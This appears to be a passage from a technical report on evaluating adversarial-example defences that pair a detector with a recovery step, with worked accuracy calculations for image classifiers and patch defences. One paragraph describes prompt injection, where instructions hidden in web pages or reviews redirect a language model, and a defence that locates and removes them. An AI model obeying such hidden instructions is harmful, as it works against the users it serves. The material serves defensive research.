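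If the unfiltered system recovers flagged images by giving the mask's label, which seems to be the intention, then it outputs the mask's label for every image. It does so by design when the two labels disagree, and when they agree, the label they share is also the mask's. Its accuracy on clean images would therefore be 60%, which is 22 points lower than with no defence. The table of perfect scores doesn't show this drop.

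### More recent cases

Some papers measure a real detector and a recovery step but never connect them. In *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022) train a network to extract the perturbation from an image. A detector inspects the extracted perturbation, and the recovery step subtracts it from the image. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers was 79.5% accurate on clean images, 19.4% on attacked images and 63.7% on attacked images after recovery.

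The 63.7% applies only if the detector catches every attacked image. Dong and colleagues' detector was nearly perfect on the kinds of attack in its training data. But when they trained it on C&W alone and tested it on equal numbers of clean and PGD images, it scored 50% because it classified the PGD images as clean. In that case, hardly any attacked images would reach the recovery step, and accuracy would stay at around 19%. False alarms may do little harm, because training pushes the extractor to find almost nothing in a clean image. Accuracy on clean images after recovery would show whether this is true, but Dong and colleagues don't report it.

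The assumption is still common. Morimoto and colleagues designed their 2026 rectifier to receive only adversarial examples. The same assumption appears in research on language models, where an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or product review that the model reads. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds and removes the hidden text so that the model can do its intended task with what remains. Against one strong attack, this cut a measure of the attacker's success from 0.50 to 0.07. Jia and colleagues also tried eight attacks designed to defeat the search, but each test assumes that a detector has already flagged the text. They point out that an attacker who evades the detector also avoids the search, which runs only on flagged text. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) makes a similar assumption in control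 engineering, with recovery plans that start from states in which the system has already detected the attack.

*FlowPure* (2025), on a purification method, reports accuracy on clean and attacked images but gives its preliminary detection results only as an AUC. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Like AURC, it summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give f or m at any particular one.

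Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a whole system in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, two years before Kao and colleagues' paper. Their system, X-Ensemble, combines a detector with a recovery step that randomly alters suspicious pixels. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the complete system lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%. On images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, it raised accuracy from 24% to 55%. The detector's AUC against this attack was 1.00 to two decimal places, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the recovery step. Builders need this kind of diagnosis, which requires both the separate and the combined results.

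A test that assumes a perfect detector is still useful for evaluating the recovery step. It measures r without interference from the detector, so it allows a fair comparison of recovery methods on the same attacked images. Kao and colleagues' results are decent evidence that their method recovers more labels than an autoencoder does, but not that a car using it would read more signs correctly.

### Finding the range of possible accuracies

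If a paper doesn't report a detector's error rates, a reader can often take them from another source and work out limits on end-to-end accuracy. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on all clean images and r be the paper's recovery rate on all attacked images. The procedure below assumes that every missed attack fools the classifier (u = 0) and that recovery never does better than the classifier on clean images.

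1. **Check which images r covers.** Morimoto and colleagues, for example, test only on images that the classifier originally labelled correctly and the attack then changed. If attackers choose images without checking this, a cautious estimate is r × A, which counts all other attacked images as failures.
2. **Choose a real detector.** Take f and m at one stated threshold, with m measured on the same kind of attack as r.
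3. **Find the limits for clean images.** Accuracy lies between A − f and A. The lower limit is for a recovery step that spoils every flagged image when the classifier had them all right.
4. **Find the limits for attacked images.** Accuracy lies between r − m and either r or 1 − m, whichever is smaller. It is lowest if the detector misses only attacks that recovery would have corrected, and highest if it misses the ones that recovery would have failed on anyway.
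5. **Combine them.** Multiply the clean limits by 1 − q and the attacked limits by q, then add.

The table applies this to Kao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 82.6%, and their iGOS variant with JPEG compression. It uses the invented detector from the previous section, with f = 5% and m = 10%. The two attacks are those with the lowest and highest recovery rates.

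| Attack and share of inputs | No defence | Possible range with this detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM L2, 1% | 81.8% | 77.1% to 82.2% | 82.2% |
| C&W, 1% | 81.8% | 77.7% to 82.7% | 82.7% |
| FGSM L2, 50% | 41.3% | 54.9% to 62.4% | 62.4% |
| C&W, 50% | 41.3% | 80.6% to 86.3% | 88.1% |

When half the inputs are attacks, the pipeline beats no defence even in the worst case. When 1% are attacks, its accuracy could be anywhere from more than four points below no defence to slightly above it, so the published results can't show whether the system is worth having. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from b. Anyone who has the code could remove it with a small experiment, by running the flagged clean images through the recovery step.

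If there is no detector to plug in, the same limits show how good one would have to be. Under the same assumptions, the pipeline is certain to beat no defence if

f < q(r − m) / (1 − q)

If 1% of inputs are attacks and the detector misses 10% of them, the false positive rate f would have to be below 0.33% for FGSM L2 and below 0.84% for C&W. VoteAlign's false positive rate is well below both figures, though it was built for CLIP, not a classifier like this one. A detector with more false alarms might still help, but the builder would have to measure b to find out.

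Papers on purification often report b, because they usually test the treatment on clean images too. In *PurSAMERE* (2026), with the lightest of three settings, the classifier correctly labels 91.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.2% of attacked ones after treatment. Since 8.8% of clean images come out wrong, false alarms can lower clean accuracy by at most 8.8 points, however many images the detector flags.

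Even a very high AUC is no use for step 2. Two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.99 and miss very different shares of attacks. Suppose the first gives 98% of attacks a higher score than any clean image and scores the other 2% no better than at random, while the second gives 1% of clean images a higher score than any attack but separates everything else perfectly. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first misses about 2% of attacks and the second misses all of them.

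The figures also depend on what counts as a clean image. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a test that filters an image lightly and measures how a deepfake detector's output changes. The test separated attacked fakes from ordinary fakes with an AUC of up to 0.997, but the separation collapsed when attacked fakes were compared with real photographs saved as compressed JPEGs. Many photographs reach online services in that form, so a builder should measure f on the images the system will actually receive.

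### What a perfect detector would already provide

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any detector is close to perfect. Tramèr proved that a good enough detector can be turned into a recovery method, at least for perturbations up to half as large as those it can detect.

Tramèr uses "detector" to mean a classifier that can reject an input instead of labeling it. Suppose a detector passes his strict test, described earlier, on a clean image x, so it labels x correctly and gives no wrong label to any image within a distance ε of x. An attacker then changes x into x̂, moving it by no more than ε/2. Tramèr builds a new classifier that first runs the detector on x̂ and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

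For this x there is always an image to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image also has the right label. It is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so it is within ε of x, and every image the detector accepts in that range has the right label. If ε is 8/255, for instance, the attacker can change each colour value by up to four steps and the search by up to another four, so the total never exceeds the eight steps the detector can handle.

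The argument has a close parallel in coding theory, which deals with sending messages over unreliable channels. The simplest error-correcting code sends each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But if it corrects errors by choosing the nearest valid message, it can correct only one. If 010 arrives, the sender probably meant 000. If two errors turn 000 into 110, the receiver detects an error but corrects the message to 111. In Tramèr's version, the clean image is the valid message and the perturbation is the error.

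This also shows that the guarantee stops at ε/2. An attacked image between ε/2 and ε from the original may be at least as close to an accepted image with another label, just as 110 is closer to 111. A perfect detector would still flag the attacked image, but the search could return the wrong label. Recovery methods are therefore still needed at those distances, even in theory.

False alarms matter in the proof because refusing a clean image counts as an error. If the detector refuses x, the search may find nothing near x̂. But the detector has already failed on x, so the new classifier can fail there too without exceeding the detector's error rate. By the theorem, the classifier's error rate under attacks of size ε/2 is no higher than the detector's under attacks of size ε, and its error rate on clean images is no higher than the detector's. If a detector achieves a low miss rate by flagging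 a fifth of all clean images, the theorem can therefore guarantee at most 80% robust accuracy for the classifier built from it.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector refuses any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This includes clean images near a boundary between labels, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* uses a version of this construction with a search radius of one third of the attacker's limit.

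### Why nobody can use the search

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and searching four steps in either direction allows up to nine settings for each, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient-based search is faster, but it may miss accepted images that exist.

The theorem may therefore have no practical consequences, because perfect detection might be feasible even if this form of recovery isn't. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but argues that a lack of computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can produce a classifier that withstands attacks on all its training images but fails against attacks on many new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. His construction needs no more data than the detector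 did. It would be odd if a slow search using a simple statistical test on a network's outputs achieved the robustness that years of work on classifiers had not.

This argument rests on experience and could be wrong. Certified defences, which are mathematically proven to resist every perturbation within the limit, give it some support. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, which by the converse theorem implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. An existing certified detector scored 37%.

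### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he worked out the robust accuracy its results implied and compared it with that of the best existing classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a more robust classifier than any then known, although none of the papers claimed such an advance.

The size of the gap varies a lot. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues had an implied robust accuracy of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. For an ImageNet detector by Yu and colleagues, the figures were only 7% and 5%, which gives little reason for suspicion. The least believable result was an implied robust accuracy of at least 74% at a distance of 8.9, for a detector by Raghuram and colleagues on handwritten digits. That distance is greater than the average distance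 from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could replace one digit with another.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested a fixed set of attacks and treated the results as if they held for all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors with adaptive attacks.

Readers can run the same check on any detector that a recovery paper relies on. They need the detector's error rates, the classifier's ordinary error rate, the perturbation limit, and the accuracy of a good robust classifier at half that limit. The check doesn't work for attacks that replace a small patch of the image, because the proof assumes that two small changes combine into one change no larger than their total size. If one patch is in the top corner and another is in the bottom corner, no single small patch covers both.

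For Kao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, a perfect detector would refuse every altered image that the classifier gets wrong and accept every clean one. The only remaining failures would be the 17.4% of clean images that the classifier mislabels. If such a detector worked at 8/255, a common limit in this research, Tramèr's search would give a robust accuracy of 82.6% at 4/255. The best classifier in his 2022 comparison reached 79% at that distance, and Kao and colleagues' classifier is a simple network with no special training. Taken at face value, their assumption of a perfect detector would therefore give a better defence against these smaller attacks than any available at the time.

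Kao and colleagues could reply that they need much less than this, because their detector has to catch only the attacks in their table. A detector can do that and still accept many other altered images that would mislead Tramèr's search. This weaker assumption is believable, and Dong and colleagues' detector nearly satisfies it for attacks it has seen in training. But the recovery rates then apply only to attackers who use one of those methods and don't try to avoid the detector.

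## Measuring a recovery method behind a real detector

Morimoto and colleagues designed their rectifier for attacked images only, but they also tested it behind a real detector. Their results let us calculate when the combined system would beat an undefended classifier, and show how wrong an estimate can be if we multiply rates from separate tests.

### Attacking the image a second time

The rectifier attacks a flagged image again until its label changes, then outputs the new label. This needs no extra training, but it does need the classifier's gradients. Morimoto and colleagues tried three ways of making this second attack, or re-attack:

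- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) here tries larger and larger steps in a single direction.
- BIM takes several small steps instead.
- DeepFool estimates which other label has the nearest boundary, moves towards it, and repeats this if the label hasn't changed.

A toy example shows why the new label is often the right one. Suppose a classifier sees only two pixel values and answers "stop" if they add up to less than 10, and "speed limit" otherwise. The clean image (4, 5) shows a stop sign, and its values add up to 9, so the classifier labels it correctly. An attacker adds 0.6 to both values, which raises the total to 10.2 and changes the label to "speed limit". The re-attack then lowers both values in steps of 0.02. After six steps the total is 9.96, and the label is "stop" again.

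If δ* is the smallest perturbation that changes the label, shrinking it to (1 − μ)δ*, for some tiny μ, would restore the original label. The rectifier can't do this directly because it doesn't know the original input x. But if the classifier had only two labels and a straight boundary between them, the direction that lowers confidence in the wrong label would be −δ*, the reverse of the attack. Real classifiers often have more labels and curved boundaries, so the re-attack can also end at another wrong label.

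### Tests on attacked images alone

Morimoto and colleagues first tested the rectifier without a detector. They used seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and took 1,000 successfully attacked images for each combination of dataset and attack. All three versions of the rectifier restored more than 90% of the labels in every combination.

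In the targeted tests, the attacker aimed for the label that the classifier ranked second, third, fourth or fifth for the clean image. The table shows how many labels the FGSM re-attack restored on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump and LocalSearch are black-box attacks. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's labels, while LocalSearch also uses its confidence and changes a few pixels at a time.

| Attack | Untargeted | Second-ranked target | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
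|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.2% | 95.7% | 27.0% | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| C&W | 100.0% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| JSMA | 99.4% | 99.3% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 76.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.9% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| LocalSearch | 91.1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

When FGSM targets the fifth-ranked label, the rectifier restores 12.2% of the labels, little better than the 11.1% expected from picking one of the nine other labels at random. A targeted FGSM attack moves the image in a straight line until it reaches the target label. With the fifth-ranked label as the target, the average L2 distance was 9.2, compared with 0.27 for C&W. The image can end up far from any boundary with its original label, so the re-attack reaches some other label first.

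A large perturbation doesn't always prevent recovery, though. LocalSearch moved images by 5.8 on average, close to the 6.1 for FGSM when it aimed for the third-ranked label, but the rectifier restored 91% of labels after LocalSearch and 27% after FGSM. The LocalSearch images were far from the originals but still close to a boundary with the right label, so the re-attack had to move them by only about 0.04.

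The recovery step didn't have to retrace the attack, since it moved the image almost at right angles to the LocalSearch perturbation. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that such images sit in a pocket of the wrong label that extends into the correct label's region, so moving in many directions restores the correct label.

Most of the untargeted attacks stopped very close to the decision boundary. When Morimoto and colleagues limited the FGSM re-attack to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step, it still restored over 98% of CIFAR-10 labels for six of the seven attacks. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so saving an attacked image would change many values by more than 0.001 through rounding. An attacker who has to submit such a file therefore has to go further past the boundary, which may make recovery harder than these results suggest.

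### How A2D measures effort

The detector in the combined test, A2D, exploits the same weakness as the rectifier. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) bases the method on the observation that an attacked image's label usually takes less effort to change than a clean image's. A2D attacks every incoming image, counts the steps until the label changes, and flags the image if the count is low. In the toy example, six steps of 0.02 are enough for the attacked image, while the clean image (4, 5) needs 25.

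Zhao and colleagues first checked this idea with CLEVER, an existing method that estimates the smallest perturbation that would change an image's label. On CIFAR-10, the average estimate was 0.385 for clean images, 0.033 for images attacked with BIM and 0.0005 for those attacked with C&W. For FGSM it was 0.274, so the labels of those images were nearly as hard to change as those of clean images. CLEVER took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, so A2D counts attack steps instead.

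The attack used for this counting greatly affects how many times the detector queries the classifier. Unlike BIM, which uses gradients, the decision-based attack DBA uses only the classifier's labels. It starts from an image with a different label and moves towards the input until the two nearly match. In one CIFAR-10 test, the BIM-based detector needed an average of 14 queries for an attacked image and 65 for a clean one, while the DBA-based detector needed 252 and 744.

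A2D can set its threshold from clean images alone. Zhao and colleagues measured the number of steps for 1,000 clean images and calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, after transforming the counts if they didn't follow a normal distribution. An image that takes c steps then gets the score

z = (c − μ) / σ

The detector flags the image if z is below −1.28, a threshold chosen because about 10% of a normal distribution lies below it. For example, if clean images took 60 steps on average with a standard deviation of 20, the detector would flag any image that took 34 steps or fewer.

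### The detector and rectifier together

In their third experiment, Morimoto and colleagues put A2D in front of the rectifier and tested the pair against FGSM, BIM, JSMA and C&W. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the DeepFool re-attack, averaged over the four attacks.

| Attack that A2D uses | Attacks caught | Attacked images labelled correctly | Clean images passed | Clean images labelled correctly |
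|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 94.0% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| BIM, L2 version | 94.7% | 89.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| JSMA | 95.3% | 90.4% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| DBA | 77.5% | 74.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The system can't label more attacked images correctly than the detector catches, because a missed attack never reaches the rectifier and keeps its wrong label. When the detector raises a false alarm by mistaking a clean image for an attacked one, the rectifier re-attacks the clean image and creates a new adversarial example. Morimoto and colleagues describe this limitation but confuse the two kinds of detector error, writing that it occurs when the detector mistakes an attacked image for a clean one.

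The last two columns are identical, as they are for every dataset, detector and re-attack in the experiment, because the rectifier has to change the label of every image it receives. If the detector flags a clean image that the classifier labeled correctly, the rectifier keeps altering the image until the label is wrong. The accuracy on falsely flagged images, b, is therefore zero.

Zhao and colleagues define a clean image as one that the classifier labels correctly, and Morimoto and colleagues seem to have tested on such images too, so a = 1. Clean accuracy is then (1 − f) × 1 + f × 0 = 1 − f, the share of clean images that the detector passes.

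False alarms here lose as many correct answers as they would in a system that rejects flagged inputs, and the result may be worse. If a car's system rejects a clean stop sign, it at least signals that it has no answer, while this system could label the sign as a speed limit.

The experiment leaves out clean images that the classifier gets wrong by itself. For these, changing the label can only help. A Japanese paper on product reviews by Akimoto, Morimoto and Ono (2025), *敵対的事例に対する日本語処理モデルの頑健性向上の試み*, gives an example. Its system rewrites one word at a time in a different Japanese script. If the classifier's label changes for enough of the rewritten versions, the system switches the review's label between positive and negative.

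Without a defence, the classifier got 23 of 3,000 clean reviews wrong. The published figures imply that, at its most sensitive setting, the system corrected at least 11 of those mistakes but changed at least 40 right answers to wrong ones. So b isn't exactly zero over all clean inputs, but clean accuracy still fell from 99.2% to 98.3%.

### When the pair beats having no defence

Morimoto and colleagues don't give any break-even points. The ones here are new calculations from their CIFAR-10 results with the DeepFool re-attack, using the formula for end-to-end accuracy. They assume that, without a defence, the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − q. The accuracies of the two systems are:

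BIM-based detector: E = 0.866(1 − q) + 0.890q

DBA-based detector: E = 0.964(1 − q) + 0.745q

Each system breaks even at the attack share q where its accuracy equals 1 − q. That share is 0.036/0.781, or about 4.6%, with the DBA-based detector and 0.134/1.024, or about 13%, with the BIM-based one. The two systems have equal accuracy at an attack share of 0.098/0.243, or about 40%.

| Attack share | No defence | DBA-based detector | BIM-based detector |
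|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| 15% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 87.0% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| 60% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The DBA-based detector misses more than a fifth of the attacks, while the BIM-based one misses 6%. The DBA-based detector is nevertheless the better choice when attacks make up less than two fifths of all inputs, because it raises far fewer false alarms, and each false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Comparing the two only on attacked images would favor the BIM-based detector, which is the wrong choice for most uses.

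These figures give the four attacks equal weight, but a real attacker may prefer one of them. If every attack were FGSM, the break-even points would rise to about 8% for DBA and 17% for BIM, and the detectors would tie at 32%. If every attack were C&W, which both detectors catch nearly every time, they would tie at 77%.

Morimoto and colleagues don't state how many images they used in this experiment. If they used 1,000 clean images, sampling error alone means the break-even point for DBA could be anywhere from about 3% to 6%.

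Assuming that the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images may make the DBA-based detector look worse than it is. One of Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers is 90.5% accurate. At DBA's false positive rate, the rectifier would spoil about 3.3% of all clean images. If it also corrected a third of the 9.5% that this classifier gets wrong, the gains would nearly offset the losses, and the system could be worth using at very low attack shares. The gains couldn't offset the losses with the BIM-based detector, because the rectifier would spoil about 12% of clean images, which is more than the classifier gets wrong.

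### Why multiplying separate rates fails

On CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, the combined system's measured accuracy was only 63.2%. The BIM-based detector catches 81.2% of these attacks, and the rectifier, which also uses FGSM, restored 99.2% of attacked images in the test without a detector. Without the combined test, a builder might have multiplied these two rates and estimated an accuracy of 80.6%.

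The images in the combined test must have been harder for the rectifier even before the detector filtered them. The rectifier restored 63.2/81.2, or 78%, of the images that the detector caught. Even if it would have restored all of the 18.8% that the detector missed, its success rate over all the FGSM images would be 82.0%, not 99.2%. The detector may catch the images that the rectifier handles badly, but this can't account for most of the gap.

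The other detectors support this conclusion. The versions of A2D caught between 52% and 84% of the FGSM images, and the rectifier restored 78% or 79% of the caught images each time. The restoration rate would probably vary more if it depended heavily on which images the detector caught.

The two tests used different classifiers and possibly different attack settings, which may explain part of the difference. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes the software that Morimoto and colleagues used to create their attacks. By default, its version of FGSM searches for the smallest step that changes the label. In the test without a detector, the average CIFAR-10 perturbation corresponds to a step of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or five brightness levels.

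For the combined test, Morimoto and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' setup, which fixes the FGSM step size at 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. If they kept that setting, many images would have landed well past the decision boundary, where they are harder to detect and restore. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' CLEVER results, in which FGSM images made with that step size were nearly as hard to push over a decision boundary as clean images.

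An average over several attacks can hide a weakness like this. Morimoto and colleagues report that with the DBA-based detector and the DeepFool re-attack, the system restored 96% of the attacked images that the detector caught. The figure was over 99% for C&W but only 81% for FGSM. They conclude that the rectifier doesn't degrade the detector's performance, which is roughly true for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 but not for FGSM.

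### Comparing the pair with a simpler system

A builder should also check whether the detector helps enough to justify including it. *A Preliminary Study on Rectification of Adversarial Examples by Slight Re-attacks* (Morimoto and Ono, 2024) tested a system without a detector. It gives every image the same small FGSM push and outputs the resulting label. The push changes the label of most attacked images because they are close to a decision boundary, but most clean images are too far from one for their label to change.

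Morimoto and Ono chose the size of the push using 1,000 clean images. They measured the smallest step that changed each image's label, then picked a push that should change the labels of only a chosen share of the images. With a share of 10%, the system labelled 87.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly and preserved 87.0% of clean labels. With 5%, the figures were 83.0% and 92.6%, and with 1% they were 68.8% and 97.1%.

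The simpler system's results come close to those of the full system. With the BIM-based detector and the rectifier, the full system scored 89.0% on attacked images and 86.6% on clean ones, less than two points better on attacks than the simpler system at about the same clean accuracy. With the DBA-based detector, it scored 74.5% on attacked images and 96.4% on clean ones. By linear interpolation between its 5% and 1% settings, the simpler system would score about 71% on attacks at that clean accuracy.

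The detector may therefore add only a few points, and it can take hundreds of queries per image. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used the same trained classifier or test images. But the simpler system is easy to build, so anyone who publishes such a pipeline could include it as a baseline.

### Recording all four paths

The combined test gives the accuracy of the whole system but not what the rectifier would have done with the attacks that the detector missed. It therefore can't show how much a better detector would help. The following procedure measures every quantity in the formula on the right images:

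1. Fix the classifier, the detector and the recovery step, and use the same versions throughout. Set the detector's threshold on images that don't appear in the test.
2. Collect clean images of the kind that the system will receive. Keep the ones that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Attack every image and keep the failed attempts, marked as failures. Record the attack settings in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Rauber and colleagues ask their users to report the software version, the images, the attacks, any non-default settings, the rule for what counts as a success, and the distance measure.
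4. As suggested earlier, run every clean and attacked image both with and without recovery, and store the detector's score and both labels.
5. Apply the threshold and sort the images into the four paths. Count the images and the correct answers on each path to get f, m, a, b, r and u.
6. Repeat the count for other thresholds, and calculate end-to-end accuracy for several attack shares.
7. Run the assembled pipeline on the same images and check that its answers match the log. A mismatch may mean that the separate tests used a different version of some part or prepared the images differently.

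The table shows four invented entries from such a log. The detector counts attack steps and flags any image that takes fewer than 35.

| Image | Attack | Steps | True label | Classifier's label | Label after recovery | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71 | Stop | Stop | Yield | Clean, passed on |
| 2 | None | 28 | Stop | Stop | Yield | Clean, sent to recovery |
| 1 | FGSM | 9 | Stop | 120 km/h | Stop | Attacked, sent to recovery |
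| 2 | FGSM | 52 | Stop | 120 km/h | Stop | Attacked, passed on |

The pipeline gets the first and third entries right. It gets the second wrong because of a false alarm, and the fourth because of a missed attack. The unused labels in the log are correct for both of these entries, so a perfect detector would have fixed both mistakes. If the label after recovery had also been wrong in the fourth entry, detecting that attack would not have helped.

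Reporting results at more than one threshold helps, and Akimoto and colleagues provide a good example. For each of four thresholds, they give the accuracy on clean reviews, on successful attacks alone, and on the full set of 3,000 reviews after the attacker has tried to alter them. They also state how many attacks succeeded, which readers need to know to work out how many of the classifier's ordinary mistakes the system corrected.

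Each path also needs enough images. The DBA-based detector would flag only about 36 of 1,000 clean images. For a recovery step that sometimes preserves the right label, 36 images could leave b uncertain by about 16 points in either direction. Reducing the uncertainty to about five points would take 400 falsely flagged images, which would require around 11,000 clean ones.

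## Choosing a recovery step that spares clean inputs

False alarms lower end-to-end accuracy by (1 − q)f(a − b). A builder can reduce this loss by lowering the false-alarm rate f or by raising b, the accuracy after recovery on clean inputs that the detector flags. The re-attack rectifier comes close to the worst case, b = 0. A recovery step with a higher b reduces the loss from each false alarm, so the builder can loosen the detector's threshold to catch more attacks.

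Suppose a detector has two possible thresholds. The strict one flags 1% of clean images and misses 30% of attacks, while the loose one flags 20% of clean images and misses 5% of attacks. The table shows how many points of accuracy each threshold loses compared with a perfect detector, assuming 1% of images are attacks and the other values are the same as in the earlier invented example.

| Cost of recovery on flagged clean images (a − b) | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
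|---|---|---|
| 95 points (b = 0) | 1.17 | 18.85 |
| 10 points | 0.32 | 2.02 |
| 1 point | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 points | 0.23 | 0.08 |

A detector that flags a fifth of all clean images would severely reduce the accuracy of a pipeline built around the rectifier. With a recovery step that lowers accuracy on flagged clean images by one point, the same detector reduces overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point. But the loose threshold becomes the better choice only when the loss on flagged clean images falls below about one point, because clean images outnumber attacks by 99 to one.

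### How Saliuitl finds and covers a patch

In *Saliuitl*, Victorica, Dán and Sandberg describe a gated pipeline that does very little damage to clean images. It defends convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, against adversarial patches such as printed stickers.

Patches tend to produce unusually strong responses in a network's early layers. Many earlier defences look for these with a single cut-off, which may suit one picture and not another. Saliuitl's detector uses 20 cut-offs and examines how the picture changes from one to the next:

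1. It takes the output of an early layer and adds up the channels, which gives a grid with one number per location.
2. It sets 20 evenly spaced cut-offs between zero and 95% of the largest number in the grid. For each one, it marks the locations that reach the cut-off.
3. It describes each of the 20 maps by four numbers: how many locations it marks, how many clusters they form, and the mean and standard deviation of the distances within clusters. Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, had already used these four for detection alone.
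4. A small neural network turns the resulting 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the detection threshold, the image goes to recovery.

The recovery step reuses the maps in the opposite order, from the highest cut-off to the lowest. At each cut-off, it inpaints the pixels corresponding to the marked clusters and reruns the classifier. If the label changes, the loop stops and returns the new label. The loop also stops if the marked area covers at least half the picture or no cut-offs remain, and in those cases it keeps the original label.

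That last rule is the main difference from the rectifier, which always changes the label. The classifier will usually still label a clean stop sign correctly after a small area is filled in, so a false alarm often does no harm. The half-picture limit probably helps too. Strong responses are spread more evenly in clean images, so the marked area grows quickly and the loop ends after fewer attempts.

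The stopping rule can also end the loop too early. If the first filling covers only part of a patch, the label may change from one wrong answer to another, and that change stops the loop.

### What its measures count

Victorica and colleagues use three measures:

- The **recovery rate** is the share of successful attacks for which the system restores the model's original answer.
- The **lost prediction rate** is the share of clean inputs that the system gets wrong because of the defence.
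- The **inflicted attack rate** is the share of failed attacks that the defence turns into errors. The model would have answered correctly despite the patch, but the treatment spoils the answer.

The image classification experiments use only images that the classifier labels correctly, so a = 1, and u = 0 for successful attacks. The recovery rate is then (1 − m)r, and the lost prediction rate is f(1 − b). Both rates describe the whole system, but neither gives f or b separately.

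The inflicted attack rate matters most when few attacks succeed. If a share s of all attempts succeed, accuracy over all attempts is

s × recovery rate + (1 − s) × (1 − inflicted attack rate)

On CIFAR-10, only 6.1% of triangular patches fooled the classifier. Saliuitl recovered 85.7% of those, a gain of 5.3 percentage points across all attempted attacks. An inflicted attack rate above 5.6% would cancel that gain. Victorica and colleagues describe the rate in this test as not negligible, but for square patches on the same dataset they usually found no inflicted attacks.

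### Results on ImageNet

The table compares Saliuitl with several other patch defences on ImageNet, with one square patch per attacked image. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the share of images that must be attacked before each defence yields higher accuracy than no defence. The calculation assumes that the classifier gets every clean image right and that every attack succeeds without a defence.

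| Defence | Recovery rate | Lost prediction rate | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | 88.7% | 0.71% | 0.79% |
| PAD | 88.4% | 20.73% | 19% |
| NutNet | 90.9% | 6.81% | 7.0% |
| Themis, given the patch size | 92.9% | 0.39% | 0.42% |
| SAC | 86.7% | 0.13% | 0.15% |

Saliuitl and PAD recover almost the same share of attacked images, but PAD spoils about one clean image in five. If 1% of images were attacked, overall accuracy would be 99.2% with Saliuitl, 79.4% with PAD and 99.0% with no defence.

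PAD may do better than this in other uses. *PAD* (2024) reports that performance on clean inputs stayed similar in tests on models that locate objects. Victorica and colleagues also tried only five PAD settings on ImageNet, compared with 100 detection thresholds for Saliuitl, because PAD runs slowly.

Two other methods in the table, Themis and SAC, lose fewer clean predictions than Saliuitl and would score higher if 1% of inputs were attacks. Themis covers a square window full of strong responses, and SAC uses a separate network to outline the patch. The appendix nevertheless concludes that Saliuitl thoroughly dominates SAC. It ranks methods by recovery rate minus lost prediction rate, which gives the right order only if half of all inputs are attacks.

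Saliuitl could lose fewer clean predictions at a stricter threshold, so the table doesn't show which defence is best when attacks are rare. Saliuitl also handles several patches much better. When the attacker split the patch in two, Saliuitl still recovered 85.4% of images, while the recovery rates of Themis and SAC fell to about 18%.

### When the model has to find objects

An object-detection model draws a labeled box around each object, and an attacker can use a patch to make the model miss an object. For these models, Saliuitl's loop continues after the first change and adds any newly found objects to the original list. Because the loop mostly adds boxes, a false alarm rarely removes a correct one.

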